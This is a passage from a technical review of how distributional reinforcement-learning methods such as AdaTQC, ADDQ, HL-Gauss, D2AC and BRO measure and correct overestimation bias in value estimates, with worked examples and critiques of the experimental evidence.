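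Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021) call their version AdaTQC in *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*. It uses two critics and stores the last 200 episodes. For a sample of stored states and actions, it adds up the next 500 discounted rewards and then adds the critics' own estimate at the end, which discounting at γ = 0.99 shrinks to 0.7 per cent of its size. The measured bias is the average amount by which the critics' estimates exceed these sums. Every 50,000 steps, AdaTQC drops one more atom from the pool if the smoothed bias is positive and one fewer if it is negative.

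On the simulated robots, AdaTQC always beat the average of TQC's fixed settings, which dropped 0 to 10 atoms from the pool, and did about as well as the second-best setting. To match one run of AdaTQC, a researcher would have to try about two fixed settings on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, four on Humanoid and more than six on Ant. The measured bias stayed close to zero throughout training. Shortening the sums to a single reward ruined the method, because the critics' errors then dominated the comparison.

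The formula for the measured bias sums the rewards without the entropy bonus. If the code does the same, estimates with a measured bias of zero are still off by the value of that bonus.

Adaptively calibrated critics (ACC), a method by Dorka and colleagues, changes the truncation in proportion to the measured gap instead of one atom at a time. It adjusts d between 0 and 5 after at least 1,000 steps, using about 5,000 recent states and actions. With five critics, ACC matched the best fixed setting on each of the six tasks, and its average relative error against the observed returns across the tasks was lower than that of any fixed setting tested. The number of dropped atoms followed a similar course in different runs on the same task, but differed widely between tasks and changed during training.

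Dorka and colleagues also trained the critics four times per step instead of once, which lets bias build up faster. SAC and TD3 then did better on some tasks and worse on others, while ACC improved on all six.

In both methods, the observed returns, rather than the learned spread, determine how many atoms the agent drops overall. The distribution provides a finely adjustable way to lower the target, but ordinary critics can too. Dorka and colleagues improved TD3 by mixing each critic's estimate with the minimum of the two and using observed returns to adjust the mixture. Kuznetsov and colleagues made similar adjustments to two algorithms that don't learn distributions and found that less bias did not always mean better scores. On Walker2d, the adaptive version of one algorithm had less bias than several fixed settings but performed considerably worse. They attribute this to applying the same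 correction in every state.

### ADDQ: what the variance of a learned distribution shows

Döring and colleagues vary the correction between states and actions. They motivate their method with their example of the two doors, which they call the two-sided bandit. If a door leads to k slot machines whose payouts have a standard deviation of σ, and the agent has tried each machine N times, Q-learning overestimates the value of that door by at least

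γσ√(ln k) / √(πN ln 2).

For σ = 1, ten machines, 100 tries each and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.10. If the agent tries every machine 100 times and only then updates the value of the door, the exact bias is 0.99 × 1.54/√100 = 0.15. Ordinary Q-learning updates the door's value throughout, and its early targets overshoot more because they rely on fewer tries, so the simpler procedure gives a lower bound on Q-learning's bias. The proof assumes that the agent spreads its tries evenly enough over the machines.

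Unlike Q-learning, a distributional agent can estimate σ. After N tries, its distribution for a machine consists of the N payouts it has seen, and the variance of that sample is an unbiased estimate of σ². Selecting the machine with the highest average makes the mean that the agent passes on to the door too high, but the variance is still right on average, because the mean and variance of a sample from a normal distribution are independent. With σ = 1 and N = 100, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of √(2/99) ≈ 0.14.

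But the bias also depends on N and k, and the estimated variance reflects neither. It stays near σ² however often the agent tries the machines, while the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If one door leads to a single machine and the other to ten, and all the payouts are equally noisy, the two distributions look equally wide although only the second door is overestimated. Döring and colleagues acknowledge that the learned variance mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. It still shows which door has the noisier machines and so, if the numbers of machines and tries are equal, which door Q-learning overestimates more.

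### Mixing Q-learning with double Q-learning

ADDQ keeps two sets of return distributions, A and B, and updates one of them at random, as double Q-learning does. To update A, it finds the action a* with the highest mean in s′ according to A, and builds the target from a mixture:

βZ_A(s′, a*) + (1 − β)Z_B(s′, a*)

The agent mixes the two return distributions, giving A's weight β and B's weight 1 − β. It then shrinks, shifts and projects the mixture as usual. At β = 1 this is distributional Q-learning, and at β = 0 it is distributional double Q-learning.

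The weight depends on how the variance of the action being updated compares with the others in the same state. For each action, ADDQ averages the variances of its distributions in A and B and divides by the mean of this figure over all actions in the state:

| Relative variance | β |
|---|---|
| below 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 |
| above 1.25 | 0.25 |

If two actions have variances of 1 and 25, their mean is 13 and the relative variances are 0.08 and 1.92. ADDQ then uses mostly Q-learning for the first action and mostly double Q-learning for the second. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, that more uncertainty calls for a larger β, but this contradicts the equation that defines the weights. It also contradicts the conference slides, where Döring and colleagues recommend more double Q-learning when variances are large.

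Mixing helps because the two methods usually err in opposite directions. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1 and 0 with standard normal errors, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20 and the double estimate 0.76. Mixing them with β = 0.5 gives an average of 0.98, close to the true value of 1. With ten equally good actions, the ordinary maximum is 1.54 too high on average and the double estimate is correct, so the same mixture is still 0.77 too high. ADDQ uses β = 0.5 whenever the actions in a state have similar variances, however noisy their returns are.

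Döring and colleagues prove that ADDQ's Q-values, when stored in a table, converge to the optimal ones if the atoms cover every possible return and the weights used for A and B approach each other. The second condition holds automatically if A and B use the same weight.

### Grid world, Atari and robots

Döring and colleagues tested ADDQ on a grid of 16 squares with a goal worth 1 and a false goal worth 0.65. In most squares, each move gives a reward of 0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. In one region, the reward is instead 2 or −2.1, which averages −0.05 and has 41 times the standard deviation. Q-learning overestimated the values of moves into and within this region, so the agent spent much of its time there. Double Q-learning strongly underestimated values. Summed over all states and actions, ADDQ's bias was much smaller than that of either method.

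The grid experiments also test whether the learned variance matters or whether any mixture would do. Versions with a constant β had larger biases than ADDQ, as did weighted double Q-learning, an older method that computes its weight from the Q-values alone. Several methods with larger ensembles, including one that takes the minimum of up to eight Q-functions, also reduced the bias less than ADDQ did. Changing the thresholds made little difference, and milder weights between 0.3 and 0.7 worked especially well.

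The spread is a good guide in this grid because the noisy squares are also the ones that mislead Q-learning. The atoms covered only −3 to 3, whereas the convergence proof would require about −21 to 20 for these rewards. This narrow range may have lowered the estimates of every version that learned distributions.

For Atari, Döring and colleagues added the method to C51 and QR-DQN and compared each with two other corrections. Double C51 trains two networks, using one to choose the next action and the other to supply that action's distribution. Clipped C51 also chooses the action with one network but uses whichever network's distribution for that action has the smaller mean. The researchers trained all versions on ten games for 20 million steps (80 million frames), with ten seeds per game.

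ADDQ scored higher overall than plain C51 and double C51, and higher than the corresponding versions of QR-DQN. It was also steadier, since the plain and double versions each failed completely on some games and ADDQ on none. The Atari results include scores but no value estimates, so they do not show whether ADDQ's values were more accurate. Double C51 is a fairer comparison than plain C51 because it has two networks, as ADDQ does, while plain C51 has one. The ten-game comparison did not include a version with β fixed at 0.5, which would show whether using the variance helps beyond the mixing itself.

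ADDQ's correction was too weak on five simulated robots, again with ten seeds. Döring and colleagues gave SAC quantile critics and compared four targets: a single critic, double Q-learning, ADDQ and clipping, which takes the critic with the smaller mean. ADDQ did better than the single critic and double Q-learning but much worse than clipping. Fujimoto and colleagues had already found that double Q-learning corrects too weakly for actor-critic agents. ADDQ only moves between Q-learning and double Q-learning, so it cannot correct more strongly than the stronger of the two. Döring and colleagues had expected this result and propose using the local variance to decide how many atoms TQC drops in each state.

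## Less noisy estimates through the distributional loss

A distributional agent could overestimate less without deliberately lowering its targets or removing the maximum from them, if its loss made the mean estimates more accurate. The bias of the maximum is proportional to the size of the errors in these estimates. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 accumulate to an excess of 15.2 at γ = 0.99. A loss that cut the errors by a third would lower this to 10.2.

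A better loss can reduce only the errors that vary, such as sampling noise or an uneven fit across actions. It cannot correct targets that are too high on average. Most studies of the question show that a loss reduces the varying errors but do not go on to show that overestimation then falls.

### The histogram loss in ordinary regression

Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, studied the loss without any reinforcement learning. Their task was regression, predicting a number y from a list of features. They divide the range of possible answers into k bins, and the network outputs a probability f_i for each bin through a softmax. The number y also becomes a histogram, with probability p_i in bin i, and training minimises the cross-entropy

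−Σ p_i log f_i.

The prediction is the mean of the network's histogram. In the version they recommend, p is a normal distribution centred on y and cut off at the ends of the range. The researcher fixes its width in advance, so the network has no distribution to learn from the data.

This loss limits how much one example can change the network. The gradient for the output weights of bin i is proportional to p_i − f_i, and the absolute values of these differences sum to at most 2, whatever the target y is. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error. If the estimate is 5, a target of 105 produces a gradient 100 times as large as a target of 6.

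In one of their three datasets, the task is to use 385 features of a CT image to predict the position in the body at which it was taken. All the networks had the same hidden layers, and the histograms had 100 bins. The table gives the mean absolute error on test data, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs.

| Loss | Test error |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 19.1 |
| Squared error with clipped gradients | 14.8 |
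| Squared error on the mean of a softmax | 12.7 |
| Histogram with all the target in one bin | 28.0 |
| Histogram with a normal target | 9.0 |

The normal target also helped clearly on a bicycle rental dataset and slightly on a song release year dataset. The one-bin histogram did worse than squared error even though the same limit applies to its gradients, so the limit alone cannot explain the gain. Imani and White attribute the gain to steadier gradients. The typical gradient was larger with the normal target than with squared error but varied much less during training.

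They also tested whether the histogram loss teaches the network better features. When they kept the hidden layers trained with the histogram loss and retrained only the last layer with squared error, the error rose to 292. With the same fixed random features for both losses, the error was 930 for squared error and 261 for the histogram loss. They concluded that the histogram loss is easier to optimise and that its features are no better. The random-feature test is somewhat confounded, because the histogram network has 100 sets of output weights and a softmax, so it can represent nonlinear functions of the features, while the squared-error network can represent only linear ones. The follow-up *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (Imani, Luedemann and colleagues, 2024) still describes the reasons for such gains as not fully known.

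### HL-Gauss against C51

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, brought the normal-target version to value learning under the name HL-Gauss. The agent computes the ordinary Q-learning target, a single number, and turns it into a histogram. Suppose the target is 2.98 on C51's grid, where the atoms are 0.4 apart. There are three ways to build the histogram:

- Two-hot puts 55 per cent on the atom at 2.8 and 45 per cent on the one at 3.2.
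- HL-Gauss spreads a normal distribution around 2.98. With the recommended width of 0.75 bins, about 42 per cent falls in the bin at 2.8, 39 per cent at 3.2, 10 per cent at 2.4 and 8 per cent at 3.6.
- C51 shifts and projects the whole return distribution of the best next action.

All three histograms have a mean of 2.98, so all three contain the same maximum over next actions. Two-hot is the one-step method of Achab and colleagues, and its means exactly match Q-learning's values when those values are stored in a table. HL-Gauss shifts the mean negligibly at this width, so in a table it would also track Q-learning. Any difference between the three in a deep agent comes from how the network learns.

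Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames with each loss. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. HL-Gauss also beat C51 in an offline test on 17 games, where the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded play. In that test, the squared-error agent got worse with long training, while the agents trained with cross-entropy stayed stable. The offline agents also used conservative Q-learning, which penalizes high values for actions missing from the data, so they already had a separate correction for overestimation.

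The clearest comparison with C51 came from a single large network that learned 40 Atari games from recorded play. The researchers took an existing recipe built on C51 and replaced only its loss with HL-Gauss. The network performed about 45 per cent better than the best earlier result. HL-Gauss also beat squared error by about 30 per cent on Atari in a network with several parallel expert layers, and by 67 per cent at its peak on simulated robot grasping.

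The return distribution is probably not the main source of C51's advantage if an agent gains more from a histogram that does not describe the returns than from one that does. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy loss matters more. But two-hot uses the same loss and fails, so the target must also spread over neighbouring atoms. C51's targets do this as a side effect of learning return distributions.

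A drawback of HL-Gauss is that its histogram does not estimate how widely the whole return varies. The histogram's width reflects only a width the researcher chose and the randomness of a single step. An agent that uses HL-Gauss therefore cannot base a correction on the spread of the returns the way TQC and ADDQ do.

### Noisy and moving targets

To find out why cross-entropy helps, Farebrother and colleagues first tested the softmax without it. Their network output a histogram, but they trained it with the squared error between the histogram's mean and the target. The softmax confined the network's values to a fixed range, as in C51 and HL-Gauss. The network did no better than ordinary DQN, online or offline, so a fixed range does not raise scores by itself.

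Noise in the targets explains part of the gain. In these experiments, the Atari games had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one. When the researchers switched this off, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well, and both beat C51. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite result for HL-Gauss, but the main text and the paper's conclusion about noise support the result given here.) In another test, they added random amounts between 0 and η to the recorded rewards, with η up to 1. HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error as η rose. The added amounts average η/2, so they also raise the average reward. At η = 1 and γ = 0.99, this increases the value of endless play by 50.

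Targets in value learning also move as the agent improves. The researchers imitated this by training networks to predict numbers from images while the numbers rose in steps from around 0 to around 32. Networks trained with cross-entropy kept more of their ability to fit the new numbers. Cross-entropy also led to more useful features on Atari. After 200 million frames, the researchers froze all layers but the last and trained a new last layer, and the agents that had learned with cross-entropy came closer to human scores. This agrees with Lyle and colleagues, who located C51's gains mainly in the softmax and the earlier layers, but differs from what Imani and White found in ordinary regression.

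The experiment closest to the question of overestimation used offline SARSA, whose target uses the value of the next action in the recorded data instead of a maximum over actions. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared. Farebrother and colleagues interpret this as evidence that HL-Gauss helps with moving targets, because SARSA evaluates one fixed policy while Q-learning's preferred actions keep changing. But removing the maximum also removes the upward bias that it causes. The advantage may therefore have come from limiting overestimation or from handling a changing policy better, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Comparing each agent's value estimates with its discounted returns would help, but the paper compares agents by scores and success rates.

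### Why full quantile updates are less noisy

Rowland and colleagues (2023) did measure value errors, and found that quantile learning usually had smaller errors than TD learning in random environments and larger ones in deterministic environments. They explain the pattern by splitting the error into two parts. The finite-sample error is the distance between the current estimate and the value the method would eventually settle on. The fixed-point error is the distance between that final value and the true one.

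TD learning has no fixed-point error, but quantile learning can have one. With m quantiles and bounded rewards, the bound on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. For unbounded rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, it shrinks almost as fast, in proportion to √(log m)/m. For any rewards with a finite mean, the error still vanishes as m grows, but possibly much more slowly. Quantile learning was less sensitive to the learning rate, and a rate above the best one hurt it considerably less than it hurt TD learning.

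Full quantile learning also had less noisy updates than the variant with one-step targets, and the form of the update shows why. For the fraction τ, it moves the estimate by

α(τ − share of target returns below the estimate).

Suppose the estimate of the median is 0, the next state's four returns are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the reward is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Without discounting, two of the four target returns are below 0 for either reward, so the update is α(0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If only the mean of the next state's returns is used, the target is 0.5 or −0.5, and the estimate moves up or down by 0.5α at every step.

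These results support the claim that learning a distribution can make mean estimates more accurate, but they come from fixed policies, so they do not measure the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. In control, the fixed-point error could also permanently favour one action over another, because more data does not remove it.

### Small-loss bounds

Separate theoretical work examines whether learning distributions lets an agent find good policies from less data. In *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that tries to minimize cost. Each episode has H steps and a total cost between 0 and 1, and V* is the average cost of the best policy. The agent's regret is its extra cost over K episodes compared with the best policy.

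Standard guarantees let regret grow in proportion to √K. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their distributional algorithm is at most

160H√(K V* d β log K) + 18,000H² d β log K.

Here β = log(HK|F|/δ), where |F| is the number of candidate sets of distributions the algorithm chooses from. The number d, a version of the eluder dimension, measures how often a new policy can still reach situations where the earlier data left the predictions wrong. This is a small-loss bound, because when the best policy's cost V* is close to 0, the first term disappears and regret grows only with powers of log K.

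The proof relies on a property of likelihood-based learning. For two distributions f and g on the range from 0 to 1, the triangular discrimination D sums (f − g)²/(f + g) over all outcomes, and the difference between their means is at most

√((mean of f + mean of g) × D).

Suppose an action costs 1 with a probability of either 1 or 2 per cent, and otherwise nothing. Then D is about 0.0034. If the probabilities are 50 and 51 per cent instead, D is about 0.0002. The means differ by 0.01 in both cases, but the data separate the first pair about 17 times as strongly. A learner that fits distributions by likelihood uses this difference, whereas squared error on the means gives both gaps the same weight.

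The guarantee requires distributional Bellman completeness, which means that applying the distributional Bellman update to any candidate in F must give a result in F. The algorithm keeps every candidate whose likelihood on all past data is close to the best. At the start of each episode, it picks the one that predicts the lowest cost and acts on it. This search is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known. Wang and colleagues observe that the algorithm essentially becomes C51 if it uses occasional random actions for exploration, a replay buffer and a fixed grid of returns, but the theorem does not cover that version. The constants are also large. For H = 10, the second term is 1.8 million even if d, β and log K are all 1, while the regret of K episodes can never exceed K.

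The algorithm deliberately overestimates values by choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The proof then limits how far the true cost of the resulting policy exceeds the prediction. This excess is the overestimation at the starting state, so the proof bounds overestimation, averaged over episodes, under these assumptions. For offline learning, Wang and colleagues use the opposite rule and judge each policy by the surviving candidate that predicts the highest cost. This is a separate correction for overestimation, and the offline guarantee depends on it.

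Their experiments used contextual bandits, in which every episode lasts a single step, so there is no bootstrapping. On three tasks derived from real data (pricing houses, rating insurance risks and labelling images), the distributional algorithm had lower costs than one trained with squared error. It also beat FastCB, which learns only the mean and has a comparable small-loss bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory cannot fully explain this last result.

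### Second-order bounds

Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, prove a sharper bound for the same algorithm under the same assumptions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

H√(d β × (Var₁ + Var₂ + … + Var_K)) + H^2.5 d β,

where Var_k is the variance of the total cost under the policy that the agent used in episode k. Bounds of this kind are second-order because they depend on the variance. They are at least as strong as small-loss bounds, up to constants. A total cost Z between 0 and 1 satisfies Z² ≤ Z, so its variance can never exceed its mean. In a deterministic task where the best policy costs 0.5, the small-loss bound still grows with √K. But every policy that the agent plays there has a fixed cost, so all the variances are 0 and the second-order bound gives fast learning.

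Learning a distribution thus brings the largest guaranteed gain in nearly deterministic tasks. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the agent does not know beforehand that the task is deterministic, and a distributional learner finds out quickly. This result appears to conflict with Rowland and colleagues' experiments, in which determinism favoured TD learning, and with the deterministic Atari games on which C51 fell behind squared error. But the theory describes an algorithm that refits all its data by maximum likelihood, while the experiments used small steps on a few samples at a time, so the guarantee need not hold for them.

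The 2024 experiments were again on contextual bandits. The distributional algorithm's average cost was 0.683 against 0.708 on houses, 0.248 against 0.287 on insurance and 0.862 against 0.890 on images. Each comparison used three seeds, and every difference was smaller than the standard error of either average. The researchers did not report value errors.

Learning a distribution may not be necessary for such a bound. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof by Pacchiano for contextual bandits that uses a thresholded form of least squares. The proof requires only that the candidates include the true mean, a weaker condition than including the true distribution. The paper also notes that distributional completeness is a stronger assumption than ordinary completeness for means.

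### Regularisation and the effect of the projection

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Being Categorical Distributional*, propose that C51's loss is ordinary value learning with an added regulariser, a term that steers the network without changing its main goal. They split the target histogram into two parts. One has all its probability in the bin that contains the mean, and the other, μ, holds the rest of the shape. With weights 1 − ε and ε, the cross-entropy becomes proportional to

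−log q(bin of the mean) + α × cross-entropy(μ, q), where α = ε/(1 − ε)

and q is the network's prediction. If the target has probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and its mean is in the middle bin, ε can be as low as 0.4. Then μ has a probability of 0.5 in each outer bin, and α is 2/3.

Sun and colleagues show that the first term becomes equivalent to ordinary Q-learning as the bins become infinitely narrow, so they attribute C51's advantage to the second. In an agent with an actor, the second term works as an extra reward for states and actions where the predicted distribution lags behind its target, which they call uncertainty-aware exploration. An earlier version, *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, calls the same term risk-sensitive entropy regularisation. The evidence in both versions is performance on Atari games and simulated robots.

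With C51's bins of 0.4, the first term is a one-bin loss, which did worse than squared error in Imani and White's regression test. With narrower bins, the term loses its weight. The split is valid only if ε is at least 1 minus the probability in the bin that contains the mean, and for a continuous return distribution that probability shrinks to zero with the bin width. The weight of the Q-learning term therefore vanishes in the same limit that makes the term equivalent to Q-learning. As for overestimation, an extra reward for poorly predicted actions would at first raise their values, but trying those actions would also expose any that the agent overrates.

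The choice of projection also affects what a network predicts where it has little data. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2024) trained two models on the same few points, one with a categorical projection and one with a quantile projection. Their predictions differed visibly between and beyond the points. This matters for overestimation because the maximum often selects actions the agent has rarely tried, whose values depend on such extrapolation. Neither projection is known to give lower extrapolated values than the other.

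Zanger and colleagues use the disagreement between such models as a bonus for exploration. On a suite of 468 small environments and on hard exploration tasks in a three-dimensional video game, their agent did better on most tasks than the alternatives, which included much larger ensembles. They did not test overestimation, but their analysis suggests a problem with using disagreement to detect it. If several models train towards one shared target, they can all fit it accurately, and so agree with each other, while the target itself is wrong. Zanger and colleagues therefore carry the uncertainty of later states back to earlier ones by a rule similar to the Bellman equation.

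### Histogram losses since 2025

Work since 2025 has mostly changed how the histogram represents a value. That representation can create biases unrelated to noise. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the error from sorting values into bins as an obstacle to accurate value estimates. It proposes a cross-entropy loss that includes the exact target value as well as its bin, and derives a bound for this loss similar to the small-loss bounds.

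Spreading a target symmetrically over neighbouring bins can also shift the mean if the bins are unevenly spaced. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) applies HL-Gauss to a search method for optimisation problems. The value is minus the number of steps left in the search, which ranges over several orders of magnitude, so the bins are centred on −2, −4, −8 and so on. If a target of −16 is spread with half its probability at −16 and a quarter each at −8 and −32, the mean falls to −18.

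Other agents compress the values before sorting them into bins. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the network learns two-hot histograms of transformed values, takes each histogram's mean on the transformed scale and then converts that mean back. Suppose the transformation is a square root and the return is 0 or 100 with equal probability. The mean on the transformed scale is 5, which converts back to 25, although the mean return is 50. An agent of this kind underestimates random returns even when its estimates contain no noise, and this bias could hide overestimation from other sources.

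## Whether recent agents still need a separate correction

Agents built since 2024 around a distributional critic usually still correct for overestimation, most often by taking the smaller of two critics' estimates. Removing the correction lowered the scores of two of these agents, D2AC and DSDPG. A third agent, BRO, does better without a correction. Its large, heavily regularised network seems to be the reason, because the same quantile critics overestimated values enormously in a plain network.

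### Taking the distribution with the smaller mean

*D2 Actor Critic*, published in October 2025, introduces D2AC, whose actor is a diffusion model that turns random noise into an action over several steps. The paper states that distributional critics inherit Q-learning's bias across "entire regions of the predicted return distribution" as well as in the mean, but does not measure this.

D2AC therefore trains two categorical critics, each with fixed atoms as in C51:

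1. The actor proposes an action a′ in the next state s′.
2. Older copies of the two critics each output a distribution for the return of a′, and the agent computes both means.
3. It takes the whole distribution with the smaller mean, shrinks and shifts it, and projects it onto the atoms.
4. It trains both critics on this one target with the cross-entropy loss.

Using the distribution from the critic with the smaller mean corrects the mean but not necessarily the upper end of the distribution. Suppose the first critic predicts a return of 5 with certainty and the second predicts 0 or 9 with equal probability. The second has the smaller mean, 4.5, so the target includes a possible return of 9, although the first critic assigns no probability to returns above 5. Taking the smaller value at each quantile would give 0 or 5, with a mean of 2.5, far below both critics' means. The actor trains on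 the mean, so the milder rule of choosing the critic with the smaller mean corrects the quantity the actor uses.

The researchers tested the design by comparing four critics on three simulated locomotion tasks: the full version, a distributional critic without the clipped double estimate, an ordinary critic with it, and a single ordinary critic. The full version scored highest on all three tasks. Removing either part clearly lowered scores, and removing both lowered them most. The paper describes the two contributions as additive. If learning a distribution removed much of the overestimation by itself, the clipped double estimate should have had less to correct, and the gains should have overlapped. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only learning curves for three tasks, with no value estimates.

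D2AC is a harder test than Rainbow because its atoms cover a wider range. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, they run from −1,000 to 1,000. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1 per simulation step, so at γ = 0.99 the true return cannot exceed about 100, or 200 if the agent holds each action for two steps and collects both rewards. An estimate could therefore be at least five times too high before it reached the cap. Rainbow's atoms ended at 10, and it lost little without double Q-learning. Hessel and colleagues predicted that such a correction would matter more with a wider range, and D2AC's result fits that prediction.

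The wide range also makes the learned spread a poor measure of how much returns vary. Because the atoms are 10 apart, repeated projection during bootstrapping can by itself add a standard deviation of up to about 35. A correction based on the spread, like TQC's, would mostly reflect this spacing.

### Removing truncation from a sample-based critic

In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) present DSDPG, an agent whose critic takes random noise along with the state and action and outputs one possible return. Repeating this with new noise gives a sample from the predicted distribution, without atoms or fixed quantiles. The critic also learns how each return would change if the action changed slightly, which the actor needs to know to improve. A learned model of the environment supplies the necessary derivatives.

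DSDPG corrects for overestimation as TQC does. The agent pools ten samples from each of two critics and drops the highest quarter. For a normal distribution, this lowers the mean by about 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for TQC's standard setting. DSDPG may need the stronger correction because it updates its critics ten times for every step in the environment. Dorka and colleagues had noted that frequent updates let bias build up faster.

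The main experiments cover six MuJoCo robots with ten seeds each. In a separate ablation, the researchers switched off the truncation, leaving the plain average over both critics' samples. They report "substantially degraded performance" and call the truncation essential for stable learning. They also removed the minimum of two critics from MAGE, an older agent that learns the same derivatives without a distribution. From both tests, they concluded that controlling overestimation is critical. The paper shows final scores and areas under the learning curves in bar charts, but does not compare value estimates with returns.

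The experiment treated a distributional agent and an ordinary one the same way, and both depended on their correction. Their critics were small networks with hidden layers of 400 units, which matters for the comparison with BRO.

### Minimum or average

An agent with two critics can also average their estimates, which reduces noise without biasing the estimate for any fixed action downward. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, averaging two critics with independent errors lowers the excess from 1.54 to 1.09, and taking the smaller estimate for each action lowers it to about 0.67.

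If one action is far better than the rest, the average of the critics has no bias, but their minimum is 0.56 too low. So taking the minimum helps when the agent exploits errors but otherwise hurts. Both methods have less effect when the critics make similar errors.

*CTD4* (2024) argues that TD3's target, which uses the minimum of the critics' estimates, leans towards underestimation. CTD4 learns continuous return distributions and combines several critics with a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements. For normal distributions, the filter weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. If one critic predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and another predicts 14 with a standard deviation of 2, the combined estimate is 10.8, compared with 12 for the average and 10 for the minimum. The weighting reduces noise, but it does not remove the upward bias that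 arises when the actor is trained to favour actions whose combined estimate is too high.

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) compared the minimum and the average directly. FastTD3 combines TD3 with a C51 critic, many simulated robots running in parallel and large training batches of 32,768 steps. It learned a range of humanoid control tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor, including some that earlier algorithms had failed to learn in 48 hours. The researchers found that the distributional critic helped in most cases and that the minimum generally beat the average, though they add that the choice still needs tuning for each task. Each result rests on three runs, and they report only scores.

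*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) credits FastTD3's distributional critic with reducing noise in the targets and the minimum with reducing overestimation. FastDSAC, the agent of Xue and colleagues, keeps the minimum and FastTD3's training recipe but replaces the C51 critic with a Gaussian one to avoid tuning C51's value range.

Seo and colleagues limit their finding to critics without layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a network layer to a fixed mean and variance. They contrast this finding with *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), which by their account found that the average works better than the minimum when the critic has layer normalisation. Both findings could hold if normalisation already prevents most of the errors that the minimum would correct.

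### BRO: a large critic without the minimum

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, make the strongest case against the minimum. Their agent, BRO, is a version of Soft Actor-Critic with quantile critics and the following changes:

- The critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number.
- Layer normalisation follows each fully connected layer, weight decay keeps the weights small, and the agent periodically resets all its weights and relearns from stored experience.
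- The target uses the average of the critics instead of the minimum.
- A second actor explores by seeking actions with a high optimistic estimate, which adds a bonus where the critics disagree.

On 40 tasks from three simulated benchmarks, with ten seeds each, BRO scored higher than the best earlier agents. The researchers then changed one component at a time on a subset of these tasks. The most harmful changes included putting the minimum back, shrinking the critic to standard size, and cutting updates per step from ten to one. Removing the optimistic actor lowered scores by about 10 per cent.

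The paper also reports average Q-values for three network designs on the suite's hard tasks with a simulated dog. All three used the BRO algorithm, so they learned quantiles and averaged the critics. The second design uses spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input.

| Critic network | Final return | Mean Q-value | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
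| BRO's own | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

An agent that earns 167 points evenly over a 1,000-step episode has a discounted return of about 17 at γ = 0.99. The plain network's average estimate is thousands of times higher. The difference is far too large for the entropy bonus or the details of discounting to explain. Quantile critics therefore do not prevent severe overestimation without a separate correction.

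BRO's own network gives a very different result with the same critics and the same average. Its final return corresponds to a discounted value of about 76, and its mean Q-value was 58. Nauman and colleagues conclude that regularisation lets them drop the minimum without overestimation. The figures rule out an explosion of the estimates but not a moderate bias. The mean Q-value is averaged over all of training, including the early period when the dog could hardly stand, and the paper does not subtract the returns that the agent earned at the time.

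Layer normalisation plausibly helps by limiting how far a critic can extrapolate. A critic's last layer computes a weighted sum of its input features, so the estimate cannot exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature vector, plus a constant. Layer normalisation bounds the length of the feature vector, and weight decay discourages large weights. Without layer normalisation, features can keep growing as an action moves away from the training data, and the actor moves towards whatever actions the critic rates highly. This explanation comes from the structure of the networks, and the BRO experiments do not test it in isolation.

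The network with spectral normalisation had far lower Q-values than the plain network but the worst scores, and its critic still made large errors on its own targets. Nauman and colleagues take this as a sign that no single cause explains why agents fail on these tasks.

Removing clipped double Q-learning hurt D2AC, the opposite of BRO's result, even though D2AC's small critics also use layer normalisation and weight decay. Any of several differences could explain this. Without clipped double Q-learning, D2AC appears to rely on one critic, so its ablation also removes the benefit of averaging two, whereas BRO's test keeps both critics and changes only how the agent combines them. D2AC's critics are also smaller than BRO's, with two layers of 256 units, and unlike BRO, D2AC never resets its weights.

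Layer normalisation does not help every agent. Seo and colleagues tried it in FastTD3, together with the shortcut connections that BRO's network uses, and found that it tended to slow training without significant gains. They suggest that training is already stable because thousands of parallel robots supply such varied data. FastTD3 also makes only a few updates for every 128 to 4,096 steps of experience, while BRO makes ten for each step.

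### SimbaV2 and the tasks where a robot can fall

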